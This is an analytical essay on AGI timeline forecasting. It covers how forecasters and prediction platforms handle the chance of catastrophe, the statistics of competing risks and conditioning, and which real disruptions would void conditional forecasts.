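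Samotsvety, a group whose members have strong records in forecasting contests, surveyed 11 of them for both conditional and unconditional forecasts (Samotsvety, 2022). They gave an 81% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2100 "barring pre-TAI catastrophe" and a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 with no such condition. If the milestones were the same and a catastrophe always ruled out AGI for the rest of the century, these answers would imply about a 10% chance that catastrophe comes first (1 − 0.73/0.81). Five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, gave 86% and 77%, which imply about the same chance.

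The milestones differed slightly, so the definitions may explain some of the eight-point gap. The highest answers were further apart. One forecaster put the conditional probability at 99.5%, but nobody put the unconditional probability above 80%. That forecaster must have either given catastrophe a substantial probability or considered AGI a much harder milestone.

In a new round in January 2023, eight Samotsvety members gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. This 81% is unconditional, unlike the previous year's 81%. They now defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a well-informed human with access to experts. According to Samotsvety (2023), members had begun to consider each year separately, including the chance of a slowdown and of a war over Taiwan. Two put the probability that AGI ever arrives at only 80–90%, because a catastrophe might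 come first.

Samotsvety also estimated that AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, which would raise the probability from 31% to about 37%. The group called this estimate highly uncertain. The two probabilities imply about a 17% chance of a blockade or invasion by 2030 if either would make AGI by that date impossible, and a higher chance if AGI would remain possible.

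More recent forecasts from Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes, also include "never" as a possible outcome. Its members' median dates for the arrival of AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task ranged from 2028 to 2050, with a middle value of 2031. At least one member's 90th percentile was "never", so that person gave at least a 10% chance that such AI never arrives, whether for technical reasons or because of a catastrophe.

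### What the platforms' rules settle

Barnett's AGI question on Metaculus (number 5121) has no separate outcome for a collapse of civilisation. Metaculus is scheduled to settle the question on 24 December 2199. A user who thinks that nuclear war might permanently end AI research has to place that probability after this date, along with the probability that AGI is impossible or arrives later.

Metaculus' question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has the same structure but concerns a milestone meant to be easier. In September 2025 its median forecast was April 2027, and users placed 2.2% of their probability after 2200.

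Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a version of the harder Metaculus question that uses the same criteria and runs to 2100. It displays the mean of the forecast as an expected year, which was about 2036 in one snapshot. When a curve has a long tail of late dates, the mean falls after the median, so this year isn't comparable with the median date on Metaculus even if traders and forecasters agree.

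Yes-or-no markets with a near deadline treat interruptions more simply. Traders in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on Manifold at one point put the chance at 29%. The market's creator promised to settle it as "no" if AI had not reached the milestone by the deadline, whatever the reason. A trader who expected a blockade of Taiwan to delay AI could therefore buy "no" and, if right, collect the winnings soon after the deadline.

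### When nobody is left to keep score

Incentives can make a forecast conditional on civilisation surviving, even when the question states no such condition. A forecaster who correctly predicts a collapse of civilisation gets no points and no money, so someone who wants a high score has no reason to allow for that outcome.

The effect can be worked out exactly. Let *a* be the probability that AGI arrives by some date, *b* the probability that it does not arrive and society carries on, and *c* the probability of a collapse that prevents AGI and ends the scoring. The three add up to 1. Suppose the forecaster states a probability *p* and receives a logarithmic score, which is ln *p* if AGI arrives and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. With no score after a collapse, the expected score is

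*a* ln *p* + *b* ln(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = *a* / (1 − *c*).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives by a given date, a 25% chance that neither AGI nor a collapse occurs, and a 15% chance that a collapse comes first. The forecaster's unconditional probability of AGI is 60%, but the answer with the best expected score is 71%, the probability of AGI given no collapse (60/85), because no one would score the forecast after a collapse. Prediction markets have the same problem, because money won in a ruined world is worth nothing to the trader.

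Forecasters also have a reason to go lower, because AGI might arrive and cause a catastrophe before anyone settles the question, in which case the people who predicted it also go unrewarded. If 10 of the 60 percentage points belong to such futures, the best answer falls from 71% to 67% (0.50/0.75). If 20 points do, it falls to 62%, and the two distortions almost cancel. Someone who fears AGI more than nuclear war may even have an incentive to forecast too low.

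Scoring gives forecasters a reason to ignore only events that would destroy the platform or make its points worthless. Metaculus would probably survive a war over Taiwan, a pandemic, a depression or a ban on large training runs, and its users would still receive scores. The condition implied by the incentives is therefore only that civilisation survives, which is much weaker than the expert surveys' instruction to assume no major disruption to science.

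Incentives are also weak on questions that take this long to resolve. No adult using Metaculus today will be alive in December 2199 to see a forecast of "never" rewarded, even if there is no collapse. Many users presumably report what they believe anyway. On a market that runs to 2100, traders have to tie up their stakes for decades, which discourages them from correcting a price they think is wrong.

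The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for coming close to the median forecast of another skilled group. This let the organisers score a question about 2100 within months instead of waiting for it to resolve. But a forecaster who expects the other group to overlook a pandemic scores better by ignoring it too.

A good track record can't show that a forecaster accounts for collapse well, because nobody checks forecasts after a collapse. Track records provide little evidence even about how well forecasters account for lesser shocks over long periods. Samotsvety points out that its own record comes mostly from questions settled within 12 months.

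### Whether the crowd counts interruptions in

In February 2025, Metaculus users placed only 1.7% of their probability beyond 2199 on question 5121. That low figure doesn't show that they ignored catastrophe, because a temporary interruption wouldn't appear in it. If a war delays AGI from 2032 to 2040, the probability moves to a later date within the range, and the published curve doesn't distinguish that delay from a technical one.

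The tail can only show what users thought about permanent failure, and 1.7% is low for that but not absurd. Users expected AGI soon, which left little time for a collapse to happen first. If the chance of a permanent collapse were 0.1% a year and the average wait for AGI were 15 years, collapse would come first in about 1.5% of futures. That would leave 0.2% for the possibility that AGI is out of reach or more than 170 years away, which would be a very confident forecast. The two Samotsvety members who gave catastrophe a 10–20% chance saw a much larger danger.

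Small differences in the tail probably mean little. Metaculus users gave the easier milestone, in question 3479, a 2.2% chance of arriving after 2200 or never, and gave the harder one a 1.7% chance. A careful forecaster would normally expect the reverse, though the snapshots are seven months apart and the two crowds differ. Users who set a median by dragging a slider have little reason to be precise about the last percentage point. In a 2022 post, Samotsvety guessed that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk.

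The list of key factors beside Metaculus question 5121 gives more direct evidence that some users consider interruptions. It includes a Taiwan war, American regulation and a loss of funding. In December 2026 all three were labelled "Hastens", while reliable AI agents were labelled "Delays". Several of these labels look reversed, so the list does not reliably show in which direction the factors moved the median. It also does not show how far the median moved.

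Psychology offers a reason to expect that crowds give interruptions too little weight. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)),

where *s*, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Spelling out the parts of a possibility tends to increase its support. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58% on average. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

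A forecaster choosing a date for AGI faces a similar situation. "Later than 2040" covers a Taiwan war, a pandemic, a depression, a ban and many technical obstacles without listing them. Support theory predicts that the forecaster would assign more probability to late dates after seeing the list. This may be one reason why forecasters who discuss the causes of delay in teams, as in the tournament, assign more probability to delay.

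The theory doesn't show that the longer list produces the better forecast. In the same experiment, the separate estimates for natural and unnatural causes of death added up to 126%, so listing the parts can make the total too high. Listing can also favour early dates, since a list of ways to reach AGI (larger models, better algorithms, new chips, automated research) should raise the probability of each early year. The theory also provides no number for correcting the Metaculus median, and Metaculus users may or may not have read the key factors before they forecast.

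Support theory is relevant to the gap in the 2023 survey. The respondents who gave 2116 for full automation were not told to ignore disruption or reminded that it might happen, but the survey did list a series of difficult occupations. If support theory is right, most of these respondents gave disruption little weight.

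## Three meanings of "assuming no catastrophe"

Even forecasters who follow an instruction to assume no catastrophe can be answering different questions, because the phrase has at least three meanings:

- When will AGI arrive, given that no catastrophe comes before it? This is an AGI-first forecast.
- When will AGI arrive, given that no catastrophe happens before a fixed date, such as 2100? This is a fixed-window forecast.
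- When would AGI arrive in an imagined world where catastrophes don't happen? This is an interruption-free forecast.

To make an AGI-first or fixed-window forecast, a forecaster discards the futures that break the condition and considers the rest. For an interruption-free forecast, the forecaster has to imagine a different world. Someone whose beliefs stay the same can get answers decades apart depending on which kind of forecast they make. The differences are easiest to see when the catastrophe rules out AGI permanently, as a war that ended civilisation would.

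### Why the AGI-first question favours early dates

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018) to make his readers cringe at a question he often heard: by what date do you think there is a 50% chance of AGI, "conditioned on no other form of civilizational collapse happening first"? Taken literally, this is a request for an AGI-first forecast, but Garrabrant thinks most people hear it as a request for an interruption-free forecast, which he considers more useful.

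The literal question favours early dates because it excludes futures in which a war comes before AGI. A war is more likely to come first if AGI is due in a century than if it is due in five years, so the exclusion removes a larger share of the late arrivals than of the early ones.

Garrabrant describes a forecaster called Alice. If war were impossible, she would expect AGI in the next 100 years, with every year equally likely. If AGI were impossible, she would expect an extinction-level nuclear war in the same 100 years, again with every year equally likely. The two dates are independent, and whichever event happens first prevents the other. Alice's interruption-free median is 50 years. Garrabrant gives her AGI-first median as 33 years.

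That figure is actually the mean, and the median is 29. For AGI to arrive in year *t* and come first, the war has to be due later than *t*, which has probability 1 − *t*/100. AGI comes first in half of all futures, by symmetry. Among those futures, the chance that AGI has arrived by year *t* is

1 − (1 − *t*/100)²,

which reaches 50% when (1 − *t*/100)² = 0.5, or *t* = 29.3. The correction makes the bias that Garrabrant describes slightly larger.

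Alice can't answer the version of the question that assumes no war is due for 100 years, because she is certain that war would come within the century if AGI did not. Constant hazard rates avoid this problem, and they happen to produce a median of 33.

### Four medians from one set of beliefs

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose AGI has a constant hazard rate of about 1.4% a year, which gives it a half-life of 50 years. If nothing prevented it, AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years and a 75% chance within 100. Suppose a civilisation-ending war has a constant hazard rate of about 0.7% a year, which gives it a half-life of 100 years. As in Alice's case, the two are independent, and whichever happens first prevents the other.

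The interruption-free forecast is the simplest. Without war, the chance of AGI by year *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/50), which reaches 50% after 50 years.

For the AGI-first forecast, start with the chance that neither event has happened by year *t*:

2^(−*t*/50) × 2^(−*t*/100) = 2^(−3*t*/100).

This falls to one half when *t* = 100/3, or about 33 years, which is the median wait for the first event of either kind. AGI's hazard rate is always twice that of war, so the first event has a two-in-three chance of being AGI whether it comes early or late. Learning that the first event was AGI therefore gives no information about the date, and the median stays at about 33 years.

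The unconditional forecast has to include the futures that end in war. The chance that AGI has arrived by year *t* is

2/3 × (1 − 2^(−3*t*/100)).

Setting this equal to 1/2 gives 2^(−3*t*/100) = 1/4, so 3*t*/100 = 2 and *t* is about 67 years. AGI never comes in the remaining third of futures.

A fixed-window forecast depends on whether AGI would prevent a war. Suppose the window is 100 years and the condition means that no war is due in that time, whether or not AGI arrives. Since the dates of AGI and war are independent, the condition gives the forecaster no information about when AGI will arrive, and the median arrival time is 50 years.

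But if AGI prevents war, the century can also be peaceful because AGI arrived in year 20 and stopped a war that was due in year 60. Such futures favour early AGI. The chance that war comes first within the 100 years is 1/3 × (1 − 1/8) = 7/24, which leaves 17/24 for the peaceful futures. AGI has arrived in half of those when

2/3 × (1 − 2^(−3*t*/100)) = 17/48,

which gives a median of 36 years. As the window grows, this answer approaches the AGI-first median of 33, because in this example the only way to avoid war forever is for AGI to come first.

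| Question | Median wait if AGI's half-life is 50 years | Median wait if AGI's half-life is 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-first | 33 | 4.8 |
| Fixed window of 100 years, AGI prevents war | 36 | 4.8 |
| Fixed window of 100 years, AGI has no effect on war | 50 | 5.0 |
| Interruption-free | 50 | 5.0 |
| Unconditional | 67 | 5.1 |

The last column applies the same risk of war to someone who expects AGI soon, and the answers differ by about four months. The choice of meaning matters little for the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates at this level of risk, but it can matter more than most technical disagreements for someone who expects AGI in the second half of the century.

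A commenter on Garrabrant's post found another odd result, in which making a possible disaster worse brings the forecast forward. Suppose the first human landing on another planet will take 50 years if all goes well, and there is a 40% chance of a disaster that delays it. The average wait is 54 years if the disaster adds 10 years, and 90 if it adds 100. But once the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, a forecaster who conditions on no catastrophe discards the futures in which it happens, and the forecast drops from 90 years to 50.

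The commenter presented this as a fault of conditioning, but an interruption-free forecast has the same problem, and only an unconditional forecast avoids it. Like a conditional forecast, an interruption-free forecast leaves out only disasters above some threshold of severity, so it drops by the same amount when a disaster crosses that threshold.

### Garrabrant's resampling procedure

Garrabrant proposed a way to get an interruption-free date from a person's beliefs about the actual world. Draw a future at random from those the person considers possible. If it ends with AGI, keep it. If it ends with a catastrophe in year *t*, replace it with a random future in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened by year *t*. Repeat until the future ends with AGI. Run this whole procedure many times and take the median AGI date.

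Ordinary conditioning also, in effect, replaces the futures that end in catastrophe, but it draws the replacements from all futures, including those in which AGI had already arrived by year *t*. A world that reached year 40 without AGI might be replaced by one that had AGI in year 10, and this causes the bias towards early dates.

An example with five equally likely futures shows the difference. AGI arrives in four of them, in years 10, 30, 50 and 80. The fifth ends with a war in year 20.

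| AGI has arrived by | Unconditional | AGI-first | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Year 30 | 40% | 50% | 47% |
| Year 50 | 60% | 75% | 73% |
| Year 80 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The AGI-first forecast drops the war and gives each of the other four futures 25%. Resampling leaves the year-10 future at 20%, because a world that still had no AGI in year 20 can't become one that had it in year 10. It splits the war's 20% equally among the three later futures, raising each to 26.7%.

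Statisticians have long done the same thing with incomplete data. Survival analysis studies how long it takes for an event to happen. A patient who leaves a trial before the event is "censored", meaning that researchers know only that the event had not happened by then. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Each time an event occurs, it multiplies the share still waiting by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of events and *n* is the number of people under observation just before. For the five futures, the share still waiting after year 30 is 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 53%, so 47% have reached AGI, the same as with resampling.

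*The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units* (Tichy, 2025) describes Bradley Efron's 1967 method of "redistribution to the right," which takes the probability belonging to a censored case and divides it equally among the cases still under observation. Garrabrant's procedure treats a war as censoring. A world that has a war in year 20 drops out of the study, and the worlds still going are used to estimate what would have happened in it otherwise.

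Another commenter suggested instead weighting each future by the inverse of the probability of nuclear war before AGI arrives. The commenter presumably meant the probability of *no* war, since the literal version would give the earliest dates the largest weights and make the bias worse. The corrected proposal works. In the example with half-lives, a future with AGI in year 100 had a 50% chance of avoiding war until then, so it gets a weight of 2, and the median returns from 33 years to 50. For survival data, *On the Role of Volterra Integral Equations* (2023) shows that redistribution to the right is a form of this inverse weighting.

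A third commenter pointed out that both repairs assume AGI and war have no shared causes. The commenter calculated that Alice would answer 50 under Garrabrant's procedure, which recovers her beliefs about AGI from before she considered war. But if AGI and war both depend on, for example, the pace of technology or political developments, "it is not clear what the new conditional is supposed to be measuring". The commenter thought it simpler to ask Alice what she would predict if the other considerations were removed from her model.

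### Competing risks and Tsiatis's result

Competing risks is the branch of statistics that deals with several possible events, where the first to occur can prevent the others. It began with the question of how much longer people would live if smallpox disappeared, which Daniel Bernoulli and Jean d'Alembert debated in the 1760s (Andersen, Canudas-Romo and Keiding, 2013, *Cause-specific measures of life years lost*). Demographers still make such calculations. One textbook estimates that American women in 1991 would have had a life expectancy of 82.46 years without cancer and other tumours, a gain of 3.54 years.

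The usual method sets the death rate from one cause to zero and leaves the other death rates unchanged. In 1874 William Makeham objected that this assumes ending smallpox "does not affect the mortality arising from other causes", which would have to be proved first. People saved from smallpox might be frailer than average and die sooner of something else.

Demographers distinguish the "net" probability of dying from a cause, which assumes there are no other causes of death, from the "crude" probability, which takes all causes into account. An interruption-free forecast is a net probability of AGI, and an unconditional forecast is a crude one. The gap can be large in real data. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock (2026) estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease among 156,245 Danish patients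 who had had a blood clot in a vein. The risk was 30.7% when they treated deaths from other causes as censoring, and 23.5% when they counted those deaths as preventing the outcome.

The 23.5% estimates the cardiovascular risk patients actually face, given that some die of other causes first. The 30.7% would be the risk in a world without other causes of death only if the patients who died of other causes had otherwise faced the same cardiovascular risk as those who survived. Sørensen and colleagues suggest interpreting the 30.7% instead as the incidence among participants who have no competing event. That would be a fixed-window figure, which can differ from the interruption-free figure even when the risks are independent, as the 36-year and 50-year medians above show.

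More data on what people died of, and when, would not settle whether the risks are independent. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved this for any number of causes. In its setup, each animal in an experiment has a potential survival time for each cause, and researchers see only the shortest time and its cause. Even if the researchers know the crude probabilities exactly, they can always construct a set of independent survival times that would produce them. Infinitely many sets of dependent times would also produce them, but with different net probabilities. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if one cause disappeared.

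Tsiatis gave an example with two causes of death, in which animals that would die later from one cause tend to die sooner from the other. With his parameters, the true median survival time would be 6.9 units if only the first cause existed. A researcher who assumed the causes were independent would estimate 4.7 units if the dependence were weak and 2.9 if it were stronger.

The same problem applies to AGI and war. In the earlier example, the forecaster's crude beliefs are that the first event has a median of 33 years and is AGI two times out of three. If the dates of AGI and war are independent, the interruption-free median is 50 years. If each war strikes just before AGI would have arrived, removing the wars lets AGI arrive almost at once, and the median is 33 years. If wars strike only in futures where AGI was still very far off, removing them adds only very late arrivals, and the median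 is 67 years. All three cases fit the same crude beliefs, so those beliefs only narrow the interruption-free median to between 33 and 67 years.

Statisticians have known such bounds since 1976, and *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) calls them "wide and uninformative". To narrow them, researchers have to assume something about how the events are related. They often use a copula, a function that describes how two random times depend on each other, regardless of how each is distributed on its own. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2013) shows that data on the first event can identify the right copula within many common families, but the researcher still has to choose the family.

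Statisticians disagree somewhat about whether data can ever contradict such assumptions. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* treats any restriction that gives a more informative answer as untestable. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) finds an exception. If researchers assume a particular class of copulas and have variables that affect the timing of one event but not the other, the data can sometimes refute the combined assumptions. An equivalent test for AGI would need many comparable civilisations, some with cheaper chips but the same risk of war. We can observe only one history, so an interruption-free forecast has to rest on an argument about causes.

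It also has to specify what prevents the catastrophes. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) point out in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* that estimating a risk "under elimination of competing events" requires a well-defined intervention, and that researchers rarely say what would eliminate all other causes of death. A world could avoid nuclear war because rival powers made peace, because a treaty put both weapons and AI under international control, or because of luck in a series of crises. Peace might remove a motive for funding AI, and the treaty might stop AGI altogether. Luck changes the rest of the world least and is probably what most forecasters have in mind.

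### When learning of peace makes AGI less likely

Another commenter objected to the assumption of independence because they expected catastrophes to cluster. For example, they said climate change had contributed to drought and rebellion in Syria, which drew in Russia, Iran and the United States and raised the risk of nuclear war. War also drives progress in computing. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, calculated artillery tables and ran simulations for nuclear weapons. If rivalry between countries both speeds up AI and makes war more likely, or if AI progress itself provokes war or regulation, then the absence of war is evidence about AI progress.

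Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 and war has a 40% chance. In the slow world, AGI has a 20% chance and war has a 10% chance. Within each world, AGI and war are independent, and for now neither prevents the other. Before learning anything about war, a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at (80% + 20%)/2 = 50%.

Now suppose the forecaster learns that no war happens by 2035. The chance of that was 60% in the fast world and 90% in the slow one, or 75% overall. The probability of being in the fast world falls from 50% to

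(0.5 × 0.6) / 0.75 = 40%,

and the probability of AGI by 2035 becomes

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%.

Peace is evidence that the world is a slow one, so a fixed-window forecast can make AGI look less likely, even though war does not delay AGI in this example.

The other meanings give different results for the same two worlds. To calculate them, suppose that AGI and war have constant hazard rates within each world, and that this time whichever comes first prevents the other.

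| Question | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| AGI-first | 60% |
| Fixed window to 2035, AGI prevents war | 51% |
| Interruption-free | 50% |
| Garrabrant's resampling | 47% |
| Fixed window to 2035, neither affects the other | 44% |
| Unconditional | 43% |

The AGI-first forecast still favours early dates here, and the drop to 44% disappears if AGI prevents war. Garrabrant's procedure is now three points off the interruption-free answer. When a war ends a fast world, the procedure replaces it with a world that has had neither AGI nor war so far, and most of those are slow. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) describes the same error in clinical trials. If patients withdraw because their health is worsening, treating their withdrawal as random makes survival look too long, just as Garrabrant's procedure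 makes the AGI date too late.

A forecaster who can tell the two worlds apart can avoid this error by resampling within each world and then averaging. Young and colleagues state the general rule that the calculation works if and only if the researcher has measured all the shared causes of the two events.

Stronger dependence can also reverse the bias in the AGI-first forecast. Suppose half of all worlds are in an arms race that would produce AGI in year 10, but war destroys 80% of these racing worlds in year 5. The other half are calm and get AGI in year 40, without a war. An interruption-free forecast gives AGI a 50% chance by year 10. The AGI-first forecast gives 17% by year 10, because one in six of the worlds where AGI comes first is a racing world (0.1 out of 0.6). Garrabrant's conclusion that conditioning favours early dates therefore holds for independent risks and mild dependence,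 but not in general.

In *Dependent competing risks*, Dimitrova, Haberman and Kaishev (2013) measured how much these definitions can differ, using deaths of women in England and Wales in 2007 and removing cancer as a cause of death in two ways. "Ignoring" cancer drops the potential cancer death and leaves potential deaths from other causes unchanged, which corresponds to an interruption-free forecast. "Eliminating" cancer conditions on a woman never dying of it up to the maximum age of 120, which corresponds to a fixed-window forecast where neither event affects the other.

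Actual life expectancy at birth was 81.66 years. If the causes of death are independent, ignoring cancer and eliminating it both raise the figure to 85.21. With moderate positive dependence between cancer and the other causes, ignoring cancer gives 84.07 years and eliminating it gives 107.48. The estimate for eliminating cancer also depends heavily on the type of copula, and another common choice reduces it to 92.24.

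Elimination's figure of 107 years is not a plausible effect of a cure for cancer, although Dimitrova and colleagues prefer elimination because they find it more intuitive. Under positive dependence, women who would not die of cancer by the age of 120 are also unusually resistant to other causes of death, and a cure would not give other women that resistance. Elimination makes more sense if the cure works on a shared cause, such as obesity, because that would reduce other deaths too. Similarly, 44% is closer to the right answer for a world that avoids war by ending the rivalry behind both war and fast AI progress, while 50% is right for a world that avoids war by luck.

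### Which question real forecasts answer

A forecast's literal wording often points to a different meaning from the one probably intended, and the large expert surveys are the main example. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. This instruction has no end date, so it doesn't define a fixed window, and it doesn't specify whether AGI or a disruption comes first. Respondents probably imagined a world without disruption rather than working out what the absence of disruption would imply about the pace of technology. The surveys are therefore best read as interruption-free.

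One commenter on Garrabrant's post had no data but strongly suspected that most people already answer such questions in this way, and doubted that new wording would change survey results much. Another, also without data, thought the condition would make answers comparable. Without it, some people would not think of nuclear war, while "pedants" would adjust for it.

The ambiguity is probably not the largest problem with the surveys. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for HLMI was 24 years away. If HLMI and catastrophe each had a constant hazard rate, with a 50% chance of catastrophe within 100 years, respondents who took the question as AGI-first would have answered about 19 years instead of 24. That five-year difference is much smaller than the 17-year gap the survey found between asking for years and asking for probabilities.

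Timeline models exclude interruptions by design. The models behind *AI 2027* have no variable for war, so conditioning on peace doesn't change their estimates of how fast AI is advancing. The AI Futures Project's later condition, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, also describes an imagined world. It doesn't account for what a lack of regulation might reveal about the technology in reality, which could be substantial because governments are less likely to intervene if AI progress is disappointing.

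Samotsvety's 2022 forecast, made "barring pre-TAI catastrophe", is the clearest example of AGI-first wording. If that phrase is taken literally and the two milestones are treated as the same, the group's conditional and unconditional answers imply about a 10% chance that catastrophe comes first. If the members were instead imagining a world without catastrophes, and the risks are independent with constant hazard rates, the implied chance of a catastrophe coming first by 2100 is about 13%. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which meaning the members had in mind.

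The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 has a similar bias. It is conditional on agreement before 2100 that AGI has arrived, which excludes futures in which a catastrophe prevents AGI, as well as those in which the technology falls short or takes too long. This condition excludes late dates more often than early ones, as in an AGI-first forecast.

Metaculus asks for an unconditional date, but nobody scores forecasts after a collapse. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to give a fixed-window forecast, which assumes that no collapse happens during a set period. In that forecast, AGI may itself have prevented the collapse.

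The distinction also matters when converting a conditional probability into an unconditional one. The weighted average used for this needs a fixed-window probability, because it divides actual futures into those with an interruption and those without. Survey medians and model outputs are interruption-free, so anyone who uses them in that formula is assuming that interruptions are no more common when AI progress is fast than when it is slow.

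## What counts as a disruption large enough to void a forecast

To score a conditional forecast, someone first has to decide whether its condition held. A nuclear war between great powers would break every no-catastrophe assumption in use, but most real disruptions are smaller. Since the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the world has had a pandemic, a chip shortage, American export controls, a round of tariffs and a war with Iran. Few forecasters said in advance whether events of that size would count.

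### How much has to go wrong

Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to assume no "major negative disruption" but did not say how large a disruption would count. Their condition covers all of science, not only AI, so a collapse in biology funding might violate it. A ban on large training runs might not, because most laboratories would stay open.

Lifland and Jurkovic were more specific. They excluded catastrophes, including pandemics, as well as significant supply-chain disruptions and slowdowns. They set no minimum size for a "self-imposed slowdown", so a one-week pause by a single company would break that condition if it were read literally.

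*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey about risk rather than timelines, sets a much higher threshold. Under its definition, a catastrophe has happened if over a tenth of the world's population at the beginning of some five-year span is dead when the span ends. Ordinary deaths already account for 3–4%, so reaching 10% would require roughly half a billion additional deaths. If a timeline forecast used this definition as its condition, a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories and killed a million people would not void it.

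These thresholds apply to different stages of a disruption. A disruption makes a forecast miss only if an event reduces something AI development needs (chips, money, researchers or permission) and that loss delays the milestone past the stated date. The 10% definition concerns only the event, and the survey instruction concerns one input, scientific work. None of the three thresholds requires anyone to show that the disruption delayed the milestone.

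An event can reduce an input to AI development without changing whether a forecast is right. Suppose a forecaster predicts AGI by the end of 2030, and a blockade of Taiwan then delays developers by six months. If AGI arrives in March 2031, the forecast was wrong because of the blockade, but if it arrives in 2036, the forecast would have been wrong even without the blockade.

It is also hard to say how much delay a disruption would cause, and experts may disagree even when its effect on inputs is known. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if only half as much of an input had been available. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. Their answers varied widely. Many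 said that progress would not have changed at all or would have stopped completely, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

### Covid-19 and the chip shortage

Covid-19 disrupted science. Universities closed laboratories in the spring of 2020, and conferences moved online. But AI researchers depend more on computers than on laboratories, and the pandemic had little visible effect on the growth of training compute.

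*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles figures for the compute used to train 123 notable systems up to early 2022. Excluding a group of exceptionally large models, training compute doubled every 4.5 months between September 2012 and December 2017, and every 4.2 months from then to February 2022. Growth was therefore no slower in the period that includes the pandemic.

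The compute used by the largest models did grow more slowly, doubling about every ten months between late 2015 and early 2022, compared with about every six months for the field as a whole. Sevilla and colleagues suggest the chip shortage of 2020–22 as one possible reason. People working from home bought more electronics, while severe weather and the trade war between the United States and China hurt supply. In 2021, graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip used to train AI, sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price. An analyst reported that users had to queue for GPUs that had once sat idle.

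The shortage therefore made an important input scarcer, but it may not explain the slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues also suggest engineering difficulties, limited budgets and large models that companies kept secret as possible explanations. They warn that the slower trend might be noise, since it rests on 16 models. Another researcher, Alex Lyzhov, had argued that growth stalled after 2018, noting that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Most of that interval came before the pandemic, so the timing is also a poor match.

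Even if the shortage caused all of the slowdown for two years, the delay would have been modest. In two years, compute doubles 4 times at a rate of one doubling every six months, but only 2.4 times at one every ten months. Making up the missing 1.6 doublings at the faster rate would take just under ten months.

Companies also kept producing larger models. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and in October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced a language model with three times as many parameters. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) puts the training compute of Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a published compute budget, at 10²⁵ operations. That was about ten times the trend for record-setting models in early 2022, whereas doubling every ten months would have produced at most about a fivefold increase over that period. Comparing one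 model with a fitted line is rough, but it shows no sign of lasting damage.

Whether Covid-19 broke the 2016 survey's condition depends on what "disruption" means. The pandemic broke it if a disruption is any period when scientists' work suffers badly, but not if AI research has to be set back enough to change the forecast. The second reading makes more sense for a forecast whose median was 45 years away, because a ten-month delay would hardly matter. Grace and colleagues also treat the 2016 forecast as still valid, since they compare it directly with the later ones.

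Lifland and Jurkovic give a pandemic as an example of a disruption that would void their forecast. A pandemic like COVID-19 in 2026 would therefore have voided it, even if training compute had kept growing as it did in 2020.

### Export controls, tariffs and the Iran war

The three conditions give different results when applied to five recent events. The table applies each condition to all five events, even those that happened before the condition was written.

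| Event | No major disruption to science | Lifland and Jurkovic's conditions | No catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Arguable | Fails | Holds |
| Chip shortage, 2020–22 | Probably holds | Fails | Holds |
| US chip export controls, from 2022 | Probably holds | Arguable | Holds |
| US tariffs, 2025 | Probably holds | Arguable | Holds |
| Iran war, 2026 | Probably holds | Arguable | Holds |

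In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This limited the supply for Chinese developers, but American companies could still buy the chips. A forecast of when *anyone* will build AGI depends mainly on the leading developers, so a policy can badly hurt some companies without changing the date. It might even help the leaders by leaving more chips for them.

The controls also show why a condition needs a start date. They had been in force for two and a half years when Lifland and Jurkovic published their forecast, so if the controls counted as a government slowdown, the condition had already failed. The forecast is more sensibly read as assuming no *new* restrictions, but people could still disagree about whether a later tightening of the old ones would count.

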